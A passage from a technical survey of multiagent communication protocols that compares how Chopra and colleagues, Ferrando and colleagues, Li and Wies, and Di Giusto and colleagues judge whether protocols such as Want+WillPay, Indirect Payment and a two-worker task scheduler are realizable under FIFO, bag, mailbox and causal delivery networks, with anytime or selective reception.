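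RS fails for the opposite reason, because the projections can produce a run that RS forbids. In that run, $s_1\ s_2\ r_1\ r_2$, the buyer sends WillPay while Want is still in transit. FIFO doesn't help, since the two messages already arrive in order. The buyer needs to know when Want has arrived, and no guarantee about the order of arrival provides that information. The nearly synchronous RSC model removes the problem, because the buyer cannot send a second message until someone has received the first. Every reading then permits the same single run, and all eight test protocols are enactable under all four readings.

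With two receivers, Bob and Carol each receive one message, so neither projection constrains which reception comes first. The projections produce all three runs that SS permits, and the booking is enactable under SS on any network. Under RR it fails on both networks in the table, because in one of those runs Carol receives her message first. Desai and Singh reached the same result by hand in 2008, listing this pattern of one sender and two receivers as incorrect under RS and RR. Lanese, Montesi and Zavattaro describe a choreography as not "connected" when the projected roles cannot enforce its order.

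Ferrando and colleagues conclude that RS is a good choice of reading because it is the only one under which none of their protocols is weakly enactable. A clear yes or no is easier to work with. RS works well when agents take turns. If the receiver of the first message sends the second, as with Request and Offer in Purchase, the check finds the protocol enactable under RS on all six networks. But if one agent sends twice in a row, RS rejects the protocol unless the network is nearly synchronous or something else in the protocol informs the sender that its first message has arrived. A designer who wants to allow Want+WillPay as it stands has to choose a looser reading.

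### Where the two papers disagree

Chopra and colleagues call Want+WillPay unrealizable under unordered delivery but do not say which reading they have in mind. The claim seems wrong for SS, which requires only that the buyer send Want first and puts no condition on receptions. The buyer can make sure that it sends the messages in that order.

The verdict nevertheless agrees with the table, as long as "realizable" requires the agents to produce every permitted run. None of the four readings gets a full "yes" in the column for one receiver and unordered delivery, but the reasons differ. Under RS the agents can break the rule, while under SS they always follow it and fail to produce every permitted run only because the seller cannot receive WillPay first.

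The inability comes from how Ferrando and colleagues form the seller's projection. Their rule always keeps exchanges in sequence, because the reading affects which runs the protocol permits but not the projections. So even under SS, which leaves the order of reception open, the seller's projection has it receive Want and then WillPay. When the two messages go to different agents, no agent has two receptions for the rule to order, and SS gets a full "yes". This improvement is a side effect of the projection rule, since it would be strange if adding a second receiver really made a protocol easier to carry out.

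A projection that took the reading into account would remove the problem. Suppose the seller's projection under SS is "receive Want and WillPay, in either order", while the buyer still sends Want first. The agents can then produce exactly the three runs that SS permits, $s_1\ r_1\ s_2\ r_2$, $s_1\ s_2\ r_1\ r_2$ and $s_1\ s_2\ r_2\ r_1$, so the protocol is realizable on an unordered network.

The original projections would also match their protocol exactly under the sender-receiver semantics of Lanese and colleagues, which Ferrando and colleagues describe but do not test. Even on an unordered network, the projections produce exactly the two runs that this semantics permits, which are the first two in the earlier table. This relies on selective reception, because if WillPay arrives first, the seller must be able to leave it waiting and take Want when it comes.

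The two analyses also disagree about SR. Chopra and colleagues state that under FIFO the protocol is realizable with SR, SS and RR. Ferrando and colleagues confirm this for SS and RR but find the protocol only weakly enactable under SR. The missing run is $s_2\ s_1\ r_2\ r_1$, in which the buyer sends WillPay first and both messages arrive in the order sent. SR permits this run because the buyer sends Want before WillPay arrives, and FIFO permits it too, but the buyer's projection does not.

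A better projection cannot fix this. To produce the missing run, the buyer must be able to send WillPay first and the seller must be able to receive it first. But then WillPay could arrive before the buyer sends Want, which is the one run that SR forbids. The seller never sends anything, so the buyer cannot tell whether WillPay has already arrived. Therefore, no pair of local programs can produce exactly the runs that SR permits, with or without FIFO.

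Chopra and colleagues' verdicts fit a standard under which a protocol is realizable if the projections can follow every order in which the network may deliver the messages and the reading permits each of those orders. Neither of the two standards that Ferrando and colleagues define accounts for all the verdicts. If "realizable" means enactable, SR should fail under FIFO. If it means weakly enactable, SS, SR and RR should pass even on an unordered network. Under the standard that fits, a protocol with one receiver and no FIFO fails under every reading, because WillPay may arrive first and the seller's projection cannot follow that order. With FIFO, only RS fails. With two receivers, SS and SR pass and RS and RR fail on both networks, as Chopra and colleagues report.

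Unlike the definition of Ferrando and colleagues, this third standard does not require that the agents can produce every permitted run, although Chopra and colleagues' own definition of realizability requires exactly the permitted computations. The third standard also requires the seller to receive each message when the network delivers it. The check by Ferrando and colleagues compares finished runs and has no separate test for deadlock. If WillPay arrives first, it can wait under this check until the seller has received Want.

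A designer therefore has to choose between assuming FIFO and rejecting the protocol only if the seller's projection must keep the order in which the global protocol lists the messages. In the version that Chopra and colleagues write in BSPL, an information protocol language, the buyer cannot send WillPay before Want, but the seller may receive the two in either order, so the protocol does not need FIFO. A designer who wants RR, because the seller must learn of the item before the amount, cannot allow either order and needs a network that delivers in order, a seller that can leave WillPay waiting until Want arrives, or an additional message.

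## Whether the network or the agent decides when a message is received

A seller that can leave WillPay waiting until Want arrives does not need a FIFO network. Whether an agent may leave a message waiting depends on which event counts as receiving it. The sender sends the message, it arrives at the receiver's end, and the receiver's program takes it. Li and Wies describe a model by Engels and colleagues that represents all three events by giving each channel an output buffer and an input buffer. Most models have only two events per message, so they must count the message as received either when it arrives or when the program takes it.

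Under anytime reception, an agent receives a message as soon as the network delivers it. Under selective reception, the agent chooses which available message to receive next while the others wait. Chopra, Christie and Singh, who work on information protocols, assume anytime reception, while Li and Wies, like the designers of Scribble, assume selective reception. The two groups therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether agents can carry out Want+WillPay over the same unordered network.

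### The verdict under anytime reception

Chopra and colleagues require the architecture of a multiagent system to support anytime reception, which means that an agent may choose not to act on a message but cannot choose when it receives it. They also require reception correctness, which means that receiving a correctly sent message is always correct. They argue that if receiving a message could be an error, the sender should never have sent it, because the receiver would end up in a corrupted state from which it could not recover. The network could hold the message back, but it would then need the rules of each protocol, and they want the network to stay general.

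On an unordered network, the usual projections of Want+WillPay cannot satisfy both constraints. If WillPay arrives first, the seller must receive it immediately, but the seller's projection has no step for receiving it first, so the protocol is unrealizable.

Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, give a formal rule for receiving. Kiko is a programming model for agents that enact information protocols, which state what an agent must know before it may send a message. Each agent $a$ has an input channel $I_a$ and a history $H_a$ of the messages it has sent and received. It can receive a message $m$ if

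$$m \in I_a, \qquad m \notin H_a, \qquad \mathrm{check}_r(m, H_a).$$

The message must have arrived, must not be a duplicate, and must not conflict with what the agent already knows, for instance by naming a different item for the same purchase. No condition refers to the message's place in a sequence. (As written, the check also rejects a late message that introduces a value the agent has already learned from another message, such as a Want that arrives after WillPay. This seems to be a slip, since the paper's text says that only inconsistent messages are rejected.)

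### The verdict under selective reception

Li and Wies also require a message to be available, but they add a condition on the receiver's program. If $s_q$ is the current state of receiver $q$ and $\delta_q$ is the set of steps in its program, then $q$ can receive $m$ from $p$ only if

$$(s_q,\ \text{receive } m \text{ from } p,\ s'_q) \in \delta_q$$

for some next state $s'_q$. At the start, the seller's program has a single step, which receives Want. When both messages are in the bag, the network would let the seller remove either one, but only Want matches a step in the program. WillPay stays in the bag until the seller has taken Want.

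Li and Wies's definitions imply that Want+WillPay is implementable on a bag, though they do not analyze it themselves. Their condition on receptions concerns points in the global protocol that a receiver cannot tell apart. If the receiver must take one message at one of these points and a different message at another, the two receptions may compete. The condition fails if the network can make the wrong message available.

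Both exchanges in Want+WillPay involve the seller, so before the seller's first reception the protocol can only be at the start, where the next exchange is Want. After the seller receives Want, the protocol can only be at the point where the next exchange is WillPay. The protocol never allows the seller two alternative receptions at the same point, so the condition holds on any network. Li and Wies's remaining conditions also hold, because the buyer only sends in a fixed order, the seller only receives, and a bag never prevents the agents from completing a sequence they have begun.

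The inference assumes that the seller can tell the two messages apart. If each message were a bare number, one an item code and the other an amount, the seller could mistake the amount for the item code, and the protocol would fail on a bag.

Comparing runs gives the same result. The runs that Li and Wies permit keep each agent's own sequence of events, so they are exactly the two runs that the projections produce. Ferrando and colleagues found the protocol only weakly enactable because they compared those two runs with looser readings of "before".

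### A protocol that still needs order

Selective reception is enough for Want+WillPay because the seller always knows which message comes next. In Li and Wies's example protocol $S_a$, the receiver does not know this, because the sender can send any number of messages *m* before an end marker.

Suppose the network is a bag, and the receiver has taken two copies of *m* and now finds the end marker. The sender may have sent exactly two copies, or a third that the receiver has not yet seen. If there is a third copy, the receiver must not take the marker yet, because the protocol puts every *m* before it. If there is no third copy, the receiver must take the marker, or it will wait forever. The receiver has the same history in both cases, so no program can handle both correctly.

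With pairwise FIFO, the marker reaches the head of the queue only after the receiver has taken every *m*. A bag, unlike a FIFO queue, allows a run in which the sender sends *m* and then the marker, and the receiver takes the marker first. Li and Wies show more generally that two messages from the same sender can compete for a reception only in a bag.

Anytime reception would not solve the problem either. The receiver could record the marker as soon as it arrived, but it still would not know whether another *m* was on its way. In $S_a$, the receiver learns that no more messages are coming from the marker's position in the sequence, and an unordered network loses that information.

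Li and Wies's tests of their checking tool, Sprout(A), suggest that many protocols depend on order even when agents can receive selectively. Excluding five small protocols that they wrote to distinguish the networks, the tool found 25 protocols implementable with pairwise FIFO. On a bag, 12 of the 25 passed, 12 failed, and one check timed out. Protocols with only two roles failed most often. All eight passed with FIFO, but seven failed on a bag. In a two-role protocol, all the messages an agent receives come from one sender, so the seven failures must involve competition between that sender's messages, as in $S_a$.

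### Scribble's blocking receive

Scribble uses a more limited form of selective reception. Its programs wait for a message on a particular channel and receive nothing on the others until it arrives. Chopra and colleagues represent this with a channel selector, a component between the agent and the network that hides every channel except the one on which the agent expects its next message.

Suppose a seller expects Accept from a buyer and then Transfer, a payment, from the buyer's bank. If Transfer arrives first, the selector hides the bank's channel and the seller keeps waiting for Accept. Once Accept arrives and the seller takes it, the selector reveals the bank's channel, where Transfer is waiting. In Scribble, Transfer counts as received only when the seller takes it.

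The selector chooses between channels but cannot change the order of messages within one. Want and WillPay both use the buyer's channel, so hiding the other channels does not help if WillPay arrives before Want. Scribble therefore needs pairwise FIFO for a protocol that Li and Wies's receiver can handle with an unordered bag of messages. Li and Wies's receiver can also wait for messages from several senders at once and take whichever becomes available.

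The selector makes every reception fit the agent's projection, so Scribble satisfies reception correctness, one of Chopra and colleagues' two constraints. Without the selector, Transfer could reach the seller before the seller's projection allowed it, even on a FIFO network. But the selector violates the other constraint, because the agent no longer receives messages when the network delivers them.

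### Objections about correctness

Chopra and colleagues object that Scribble reorders arrivals to suit the agent. They consider this incompatible with asynchronous communication because their definition of asynchrony includes anytime reception. But reordering does not by itself cause an error. One seller might receive WillPay on arrival, store it and ignore it until Want arrives, while another leaves WillPay in a buffer until then. If the two sellers otherwise make the same decisions, they send the same messages at the same times, and no other agent can tell them apart. Chopra and colleagues accept the first seller's behavior because they allow an agent to receive a message without acting on it.

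Their argument for reception correctness considers a receiver that enters a corrupted state and a network that knows the protocol, but it also leaves out a then-available option, in which the receiver's own software holds a message back. The agent then does the waiting, and the network stays general. This option fits their own version of the end-to-end principle, under which agents should enforce a protocol's constraints themselves and not rely on the network for message order. A seller that takes Want first from a bag relies on no ordering guarantee. Scribble does not meet this standard because it depends on FIFO within each channel.

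A more serious objection is that blocking can cause deadlock. In their earlier comparison of protocol languages, Chopra and colleagues describe an agent that is waiting for a message *m1* while another message *m2* is already in its buffer. If *m2* rules out *m1*, the agent waits forever. In Purchase, this would happen to a seller that waited only for Accept after the buyer had sent Reject.

This is a correctness failure, but it comes from waiting for the wrong message, and a designer can detect it before running the agents. Purchase's projection lets the seller take either Accept or Reject, and Li and Wies's deadlock test would reject a program that waited only for Accept. Chopra and colleagues do not give a protocol that passes such a test and then deadlocks. The risk is greater when *m1* and *m2* come from different senders, because a receiver that watches only one channel cannot detect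 that *m2* has arrived on the other. A receiver that can wait on both channels avoids this problem.

Li and Wies's guarantee also depends on two assumptions about the network: a channel can always accept another message, and no messages are lost. If a buffer has limited space, postponed messages may fill it and keep out the one the agent is waiting for. If Want is lost, the seller never reaches the step at which it could take WillPay.

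Kiko agents can sometimes continue after such a loss. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) presents a version of Flexible Purchase as an information protocol in which Payment repeats the identifier and the item from Request. A seller that receives Payment can therefore ship the item even if it has not received Request. A seller whose projection begins with Request would have to wait for the buyer to resend Request. The advantage depends on the contents of the messages as well as on the rule for receiving them, since the seller could not determine what to ship from a Payment that gave only an amount.

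### Objections about autonomy

Other objections apply even when selective reception produces no errors. Chopra and colleagues propose a noninterference principle, under which a protocol must not prevent an agent from reasoning in legitimate ways. A seller may want to process WillPay before Want, or Transfer before Accept. Chopra and colleagues hold that the seller does not have to justify this preference, because agents are autonomous. Scribble's selector prevents such a seller from seeing the message it wants to process first.

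Christie and colleagues argue that a fixed order of reception can only delay information. In their example, a seller sends a buyer Quote, which gives a price, and then withdraws the offer with Rescind. If Rescind arrives first, a Kiko buyer adds it to its history immediately, and Kiko then stops presenting Buy as a possible message for that purchase. The buyer therefore avoids wasted effort, such as asking a colleague to approve the offer.

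If the buyer had to take Quote first, Rescind would wait in the buffer until Quote arrived. The buyer could then take both messages in quick succession, so the delay might do little harm. But a program that acted on Quote before checking for another message could ask for approval, or even send Buy, after Rescind had reached the buyer's machine. Neither rule for receiving helps if Rescind is still in transit when the buyer sends Buy.

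When selective reception delays a message, the agent can still reason about it privately if the software lets the agent inspect its buffer. Li and Wies's model describes only sends and receptions, so a seller can look at a waiting WillPay and start a credit check without violating the model. The seller cannot do this if the selector hides the message. Even a seller that can see WillPay may have to wait for Want before sending a message in response, because its projection may not permit that message yet.

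Another reply is that selective reception keeps programs simple. Suppose a shipper needs an address from the buyer and an item from the seller before it can deliver. With blocking receives, its program takes the address, then the item, and then delivers, whatever order the messages arrive in. Christie and colleagues describe the extra work this can save in discussing Stellar, an earlier programming model that needs separate code for each type of incoming message. A Stellar programmer would write one piece of code for the address and another for the item, and each would have to check whether the shipper could deliver yet.

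Kiko weakens this argument because it removes the extra work without making the shipper receive messages in a fixed order. Its adapter, the software between the agent and the network, records messages as they arrive and determines which messages the agent now has enough information to send. The programmer writes one piece of code for the delivery, and that code runs once the shipper has both the address and the item. As Chopra and colleagues point out, the programmer never has to name the next message and wait for it. The shipper still waits before delivering, but it can see and use each message as soon as it arrives.

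## Messages from different senders: too little order and too much

Pairwise FIFO orders two messages only if they have the same sender and the same receiver, so when two agents each write to a third, either message may arrive first. Some protocols fail without an order between these messages. Others don't need one and fail on a network that imposes it, because both messages go into a single queue and the receiver can't take the second before the first.

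### A payment that overtakes the acceptance

The seller who expects Accept from a buyer and then Transfer from the buyer's bank comes from a protocol called Indirect Payment. Chopra and colleagues use it to argue that pairwise FIFO is inadequate once more than two agents take part. The protocol has four exchanges:

1. The seller sends Offer to the buyer.
2. The buyer sends Accept to the seller.
3. The buyer sends Instruct, a payment instruction, to the bank.
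4. The bank sends Transfer, the funds, to the seller.

The projections keep this order:

- buyer: receive Offer, send Accept, send Instruct
- bank: receive Instruct, send Transfer
- seller: send Offer, receive Accept, receive Transfer

Each of the four messages has a different sender and receiver pair, so no channel carries more than one message. Pairwise FIFO only restricts messages that share a channel, so it holds whatever order the messages arrive in.

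Now suppose that Accept is slow. The buyer sends Accept and then Instruct. The bank receives Instruct and sends Transfer, which reaches the seller while Accept is still in transit. This can happen because an asynchronous network does not guarantee that one direct message will arrive before two sent in sequence through the bank. The buyer and the bank have followed their projections, but the seller now has a message that its own projection does not yet allow it to receive.

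Under anytime reception, this alone makes the protocol unrealizable. Chopra and colleagues report that Trace-C rejects it for this reason and that Trace-F with FIFO rejects it under all four readings of "before". Scribble accepts it because its channel selector keeps the receiver from seeing Transfer until Accept has arrived.

The seller can largely make sense of a Transfer that arrives before Accept. In Chopra and colleagues' BSPL version, Transfer carries the purchase identifier that the seller created when it sent Offer, so the seller can match the money to the offer. It can also infer that the buyer has accepted, because no permitted enactment contains a Transfer without an earlier Accept. It lacks only the contents of Accept and, in the languages that fix an order of reception, permission to receive Transfer first.

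As with Want+WillPay, selective reception removes the problem even if the network guarantees no order. Under Li and Wies's conditions, Indirect Payment is implementable on all five of their networks, including the bag. The missing order causes a failure only if the seller must receive messages both as they arrive and in the listed order.

### The same run with causal delivery and with a mailbox

Causal delivery rules out the early Transfer for the same reason it prevented Ship from arriving before Address in the three-agent sale. The buyer sends Accept before Instruct, and the bank sends Transfer only after receiving Instruct, so the seller must receive Accept before Transfer.

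A mailbox gives the same result if a message enters the seller's queue as soon as it is sent. After the buyer receives Offer, the queue then changes as follows.

| Event | Seller's queue afterwards |
|---|---|
| Buyer sends Accept | Accept |
| Buyer sends Instruct to the bank | Accept |
| Bank receives Instruct | Accept |
| Bank sends Transfer | Accept, Transfer |

Accept enters the queue before the buyer sends Instruct, so Transfer always enters after it. A quick seller may take Accept out of the queue before Transfer enters, but it still receives Accept first.

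The proviso about the moment of sending matters in practice because many real mailboxes, including Erlang's, fill in order of arrival. Transfer may then enter the queue while Accept is still on its way. A seller that can take only the message at the head would be worse off than with pairwise FIFO. It would wait forever, because Accept would arrive behind a Transfer that the seller is not yet allowed to take. Erlang avoids this because its receive instruction can skip messages.

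A queue that each message enters the moment it is sent is much easier to build for programs that run on a single machine. Di Giusto and colleagues describe the mailbox as a low-overhead implementation of causal delivery, suitable when a system needs some of its guarantees but not all of its flexibility.

### Do conclusions about FIFO hold for stronger networks?

Chopra and colleagues discuss Trace-F mainly with pairwise FIFO. They say that every other model a designer can choose, except unordered delivery, is strictly stronger than FIFO, so their conclusions for FIFO also hold for those models. The stronger models in Trace-F are causal delivery, the mailbox, the sender queue, the single shared queue and the nearly synchronous RSC model.

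Their conclusion about Indirect Payment does not apply to the five stronger models. It depended on Transfer being able to reach the seller before Accept. Causal delivery prevents this, and the other four models are stricter than causal delivery.

Causal delivery rules out the early Transfer, so the seller's projection can follow every order in which its messages may arrive. By the standard that best fits the verdicts of Chopra and colleagues on other protocols, Indirect Payment then passes under SS, which constrains only the order of sending, and under the looser SR. It still fails under RS and RR, because the bank may receive Instruct while Accept is in transit to the seller. The verdict with FIFO, that the protocol fails under every reading, therefore does not hold with causal delivery.

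By the equality test of Ferrando and colleagues, Indirect Payment under SS is "weakly enactable" with both pairwise FIFO and causal delivery. SS allows the buyer to send Accept before Offer has arrived, but the buyer's projection makes it wait for Offer, so the projections cannot produce every permitted run. Transfer does not affect this result. In the RSC model the difference disappears because only one run is possible, and the protocol is fully enactable under all four readings. So even by this test, the verdict does not hold for one of the stronger models.

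The remark is easier to defend as a claim about design principles, which is how Chopra and colleagues introduce it. Their objection to relying on the network for message order still holds, because a seller that is safe only with causal delivery would break if the system moved to a network with pairwise FIFO. Their objection about noninterference also holds, because causal delivery makes it harder for a seller to process Transfer early. The delivery layer holds Transfer back until Accept has arrived.

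Chopra and colleagues argue that ordering guarantees bring little benefit because they may be insufficient anyway, and they cite the fact that FIFO was insufficient for Indirect Payment. A stronger guarantee is sufficient for that protocol, which weakens their argument. Showing that stronger guarantees can also be insufficient requires a protocol in which no chain of messages connects the two senders.

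### Two senders and one queue

In the smallest protocol of this kind, $p_1$ sends a message to $q$, and then $p_2$ sends a message to $q$. For example, $p_1$ and $p_2$ could be suppliers that each send a quote to a buyer $q$, in a protocol that lists $p_1$'s quote first. Neither supplier receives anything, so $p_2$ cannot know whether $p_1$ has sent its quote.

If $q$ must receive each message on arrival, its projection fails on every asynchronous network considered so far. Causal delivery doesn't order the two messages, because neither send could have influenced the other. A mailbox orders them by when they were sent, but $p_2$ may send first. This gives Chopra and colleagues an example that also works against the stronger models.

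With selective reception, whether the protocol can be carried out depends on the network, and a bag, which guarantees no ordering, does better than a mailbox. Li and Wies use the protocol to show this, as do Di Giusto and colleagues. With pairwise FIFO, $q$ has a separate queue for each supplier, so it can take $p_1$'s message and then $p_2$'s even if $p_2$'s arrives first. A bag also works, because $q$ can take $p_1$'s message whatever else is in the bag. The two messages may even have identical contents, since each carries its sender's name.

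In a mailbox, $p_2$'s message can be ahead of $p_1$'s in the queue. If the program of $q$ allows it to take only $p_1$'s message, $q$ can't proceed, because the queue delivers $p_2$'s first. Both suppliers have finished, so no further step is possible, and the system is deadlocked with messages still in the queue.

Let $s_1$ and $r_1$ be the sending and receiving of $p_1$'s message, and $s_2$ and $r_2$ the sending and receiving of $p_2$'s. The projections allow three orders of events.

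| Order of events | Pairwise FIFO or bag | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1\ r_1\ s_2\ r_2$ | finishes | finishes |
| $s_1\ s_2\ r_1\ r_2$ | finishes | finishes |
| $s_2\ s_1\ r_1\ r_2$ | finishes | stuck after $s_2\ s_1$ |

A stricter network allows fewer runs, and here the mailbox rules out the third one. But it rules out only the end of that run, so $p_2$ can still send first, and then the run cannot finish.

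No other program for $q$ would help. As Li and Wies point out, $q$ can avoid the deadlock only if it can receive $p_2$'s message first, which the protocol does not permit. A program that allowed this would therefore fail the fidelity test. Changing the suppliers' programs would not help either, because the suppliers receive no messages and so have none to wait for.

This is the clearest case of a FIFO guarantee making a protocol unrealizable. The protocol works with a bag, which guarantees no order, but fails with a mailbox, which guarantees that $q$ receives messages in the order in which the suppliers sent them. It fails because the suppliers share a queue. Pairwise FIFO and sender queues are also FIFO, but they keep the suppliers' messages in separate queues, so $q$ can choose between them. A single queue for the whole network fails in the same way as a mailbox.

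Stricter ordering does not always do more damage. Di Giusto and colleagues find that the protocol is realizable again with fully synchronous communication. There, $p_2$ cannot send until $q$ is ready to take its message, so $p_2$ has to wait for $p_1$ without knowing it. The looser RSC model does not ensure this wait if a sender may fill the single slot whenever it is empty. Then $p_2$'s message could occupy the slot and $q$ would refuse it, leaving $p_1$ unable to send.

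A check that looks only at finished runs misses all this. In the results of Ferrando and colleagues, the two-sender protocol is enactable over a mailbox under both SS and RR. Under SS the mailbox appears to help, because the same protocol is not enactable with pairwise ordering or with a bag. SS requires $p_1$ to send first, and on those networks the projections can produce the third run, in which $p_2$ sends first. On a mailbox $p_2$ can still send first, but the agents then get stuck. Because the third run never finishes, it is left out of the comparison and the remaining two runs match, which wrongly suggests that the mailbox makes $p_2$ wait for $p_1$.

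Several benchmark protocols, including one called TwoBuyer, follow this pattern. Li and Wies's tool accepts them with pairwise FIFO and with a bag, but they fail with a mailbox.

A designer who has to use a mailbox can repair the protocol by permitting both orders of the quotes if their order is irrelevant. $q$ can then take whichever message is at the head. This requires a language that can leave the order open. The notation of Li and Wies cannot, because the two orders would have to be branches that start with different senders, and they require a single sender to decide at each branching point. The global protocols of Di Giusto and colleagues do not have this restriction. If the order does matter, the designer can have $p_1$ tell $p_2$ when it has sent its quote. This extra message creates a causal chain between the two sends, as Instruct does in Indirect Payment, so $p_1$'s quote is always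 ahead of $p_2$'s in the mailbox.

### When the shared queue is what makes a protocol work

A mailbox can break a protocol that works with pairwise FIFO, but Li and Wies conjecture that every protocol implementable over a mailbox is also implementable with pairwise FIFO. An example from Di Giusto and colleagues, with three agents and two branches, appears to refute this conjecture.

| First branch | Second branch |
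|---|---|
| $p$ sends $m_1$ to $q$ | $p$ sends $m_1'$ to $q$ |
| $p$ sends $m_2$ to $r$ | $q$ sends $m_4$ to $r$ |
| $p$ sends $m_3$ to $q$ | $q$ sends $m_3'$ to $p$ |
| $q$ sends $m_4$ to $r$ | $p$ sends $m_2$ to $r$ |

Agent $r$ receives the same two messages in both branches, $m_2$ from $p$ and $m_4$ from $q$, but in opposite orders. It receives nothing else, so it can tell the branches apart only by that order. Pairwise FIFO puts the two messages in separate queues, so in the first branch $m_2$ may arrive late and $r$ may find only $m_4$. It must accept $m_4$, because $m_4$ should come first in the second branch. Agent $r$ then follows the second branch while $p$ and $q$ follow the first.

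With a mailbox, the receiver can always correctly take the message at the head of the queue. In the first branch, $p$ sends $m_2$ before $m_3$, and $q$ sends $m_4$ only after receiving $m_3$, so $m_2$ enters the queue before $m_4$. In the second branch, $m_3'$ forces the opposite order in the same way.

Di Giusto and colleagues use the example to show that a protocol realizable on one network may not be realizable on a weaker one, and they do not discuss the conjecture. But the example seems to meet the requirements that Li and Wies place on protocols. In particular, $p$ alone decides between the branches. If so, neither class of protocols contains the other, because the two-sender protocol needs separate queues and this one needs a shared queue or an equivalent.

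Causal delivery would also guarantee that $r$ receives the messages in the right order, because in each branch a chain of messages links the first send to $r$ with the second. The same is true of Accept and Transfer in Indirect Payment. The two-sender protocol has no such chain, so the order in the mailbox depends only on which supplier was faster.

A mailbox keeps causally related messages in sequence, which these examples can use, but it also imposes an order on unrelated messages, which no agent can predict or control. With causal delivery and selective reception, an agent gets only the causal order, and all three protocols work.

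### A task scheduler with two workers

In small examples, it is easy to see whether an agent lacks information or merely cannot reach the message it needs. Li and Wies use a larger protocol with both problems, one hiding the other. A scheduler $s$ can give a full task to either of two workers, $w_1$ and $w_2$, or half to each. Worker $w_2$ always does its work at once and returns the result to the scheduler. Worker $w_1$ may do its own work or pass some or all of it to $w_2$.

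| Branch | The scheduler sends | Then $w_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | *full* to $w_1$ | sends *half* to $w_2$ |
| 1b | *full* to $w_1$ | does the work itself |
| 2 | *full* to $w_2$ | has no task |
| 3c | *half* to $w_1$ and *half* to $w_2$ | sends *half* to $w_2$ |
| 3d | *half* to $w_1$ and *half* to $w_2$ | does the work itself |

The scheduler alone picks the number and $w_1$ alone picks the letter, so all the choices are local. The protocol still fails on every asynchronous network that Li and Wies consider.

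The difficulty arises when $w_2$ has received nothing and finds *half* from $w_1$. In branch 1a, this is the only message $w_2$ will get, so it has to take the message, do the work and reply to the scheduler. If it waits for another message, the agents deadlock. In branch 3c, the scheduler has also assigned *half* to $w_2$, and the protocol puts the scheduler's message first. If $w_2$ replies to the scheduler before receiving that message, the enactment violates the protocol. The history of $w_2$ is the same in both branches, so no program can act correctly in both.

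A stronger delivery guarantee does not help, because $w_1$ can receive its half and pass the work on to $w_2$ before the scheduler has sent its own message to $w_2$. The two sends to $w_2$ are independent, so even a network that delivers all messages in the order they were sent will deliver *half* from $w_1$ first if $w_1$ sent it first.

To repair the protocol, Li and Wies propose renaming the message that $w_1$ sends in branch 1a from *half* to *delegate*. Worker $w_2$ can now wait for either *half* from the scheduler or *delegate* from $w_1$. The scheduler's *half* means the protocol is in branch 3, and *delegate* means it is in branch 1a. The two can't both occur, so $w_2$ can safely act on whichever it finds. If *half* from $w_1$ comes early in branch 3c, $w_2$ leaves it in the queue for messages from $w_1$ and waits for the scheduler's message. This change makes the protocol implementable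 with pairwise FIFO.

The protocol still fails over a FIFO mailbox. In branch 3c, *half* from $w_1$ may enter $w_2$'s only queue before *half* from the scheduler. The new name has removed the ambiguity because *half* from $w_1$ now occurs only in branch 3c. A programmer who could inspect the queue would know which branch the agents were in and that $w_2$ should take the scheduler's message next. But that message is behind the one from $w_1$, so $w_2$ must either violate the protocol's order by taking the message at the head or wait forever. This is the same problem as in the two-sender protocol, with the scheduler in the place of $p_1$ and $w_1$ in the place of $p_2$.

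If $w_2$'s mailbox is an unordered collection instead of a queue, the renamed protocol works without further changes. Li and Wies call a network with such mailboxes a mailbag. Worker $w_2$ can take the scheduler's *half* wherever it is in the mailbox and leave the one from $w_1$ for later. The original protocol would still fail, because $w_2$ can take any message that is present but cannot tell whether another is coming.

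A designer who has to keep the FIFO mailbox can have the scheduler send *done* to $w_1$ after it has sent *half* to $w_2$, and require $w_1$ to receive *done* before it passes on its work. The scheduler's *half* is then already in $w_2$'s queue when *half* from $w_1$ joins it. This adds a message and delays $w_1$, even in enactments where the messages would have come in the right order anyway. The scheduler could produce the same order without the extra message or the wait for it by writing to $w_2$ before it writes to $w_1$. Worker $w_1$ could not pass on any work until it had received its own half, and by then the scheduler's message to $w_2$ would be in the queue.

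Either change guarantees only the order in which messages are sent, so whether it works depends on when messages enter the queue. Li and Wies explain the mailbox informally as a queue in order of arrival, but in their formal definition a message enters the queue as soon as it is sent. On a network where messages enter the queue only on arrival, the scheduler's *half* could still be in transit when $w_1$ receives *done* and passes on its work. To prevent this, the scheduler should wait for $w_2$'s result before it sends *done*, since the result proves that $w_2$ has received its half.

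Waiting for the result would also fix the order in which results reach the scheduler. In branch 3d both workers return results to the scheduler, and if they work independently, either result may enter its queue first. A protocol that lists $w_2$'s result before $w_1$'s would then have the same fault at the scheduler that the designer has just removed at $w_2$. If *done* follows $w_2$'s result, and $w_1$ waits for *done* before it replies, the results can arrive in only one order, but the workers no longer work in parallel.

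## How to decide whether a protocol is realizable on a given network

Li and Wies explain the faults in the task scheduler by working out what one worker can know at a given moment. This is feasible for three agents and five branches, but in a larger protocol a fault may appear only after a long series of choices, and a repair that works on one network may fail on another. They therefore give a general test with four conditions, two of which depend on the network. A protocol is realizable exactly when it meets all four.

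### Earlier procedures

Alur and colleagues had already found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides safe realizability, the version that rules out deadlock, for protocols that consist of a finite list of message sequence charts. But a protocol with a loop has infinitely many enactments, so designers describe it with a graph that shows which charts may follow which. In 2003 Markus Lohrey proved that no algorithm can decide safe realizability for all such graphs. According to Li and Wies, his results hold both with and without FIFO channels.

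Lohrey's graphs let different agents start the branches of a choice. If a single sender decides at every branching point and the protocol has finitely many states, the problem is decidable. Earlier exact methods for this case computed a local program for each agent and then checked the programs. That approach fails when messages carry unrestricted data, such as prices, because the protocol may have infinitely many states. *Characterizing Implementability of Global Protocols with Infinite States and Data* (Li, Stutz and colleagues, 2025) avoids computing local programs by checking three "Coherence Conditions" on the global protocol. Those conditions assume pairwise FIFO. Li and Wies keep two of them, generalize the third and add a fourth.

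### States that look the same to an agent

The test treats a global protocol as a graph. Each state is a point in the interaction, and each arrow is an exchange, written $p \to q : m$ when $p$ sends $m$ to $q$. All arrows leaving a state must have the same sender, and no two may carry the same message to the same receiver. A state is final if and only if no arrow leaves it.

Let $w$ be a sequence of exchanges that leads from the start to a state $s$, and let $w{\Downarrow}_p$ be what remains of $w$ after deleting the exchanges in which $p$ takes no part. Suppose that another sequence $w'$ leads to a state $s'$. The two states are indistinguishable to $p$ if

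$$w{\Downarrow}_p = w'{\Downarrow}_p.$$

In that case, $p$ has the same history at both states and has to behave in a way that is correct at both.

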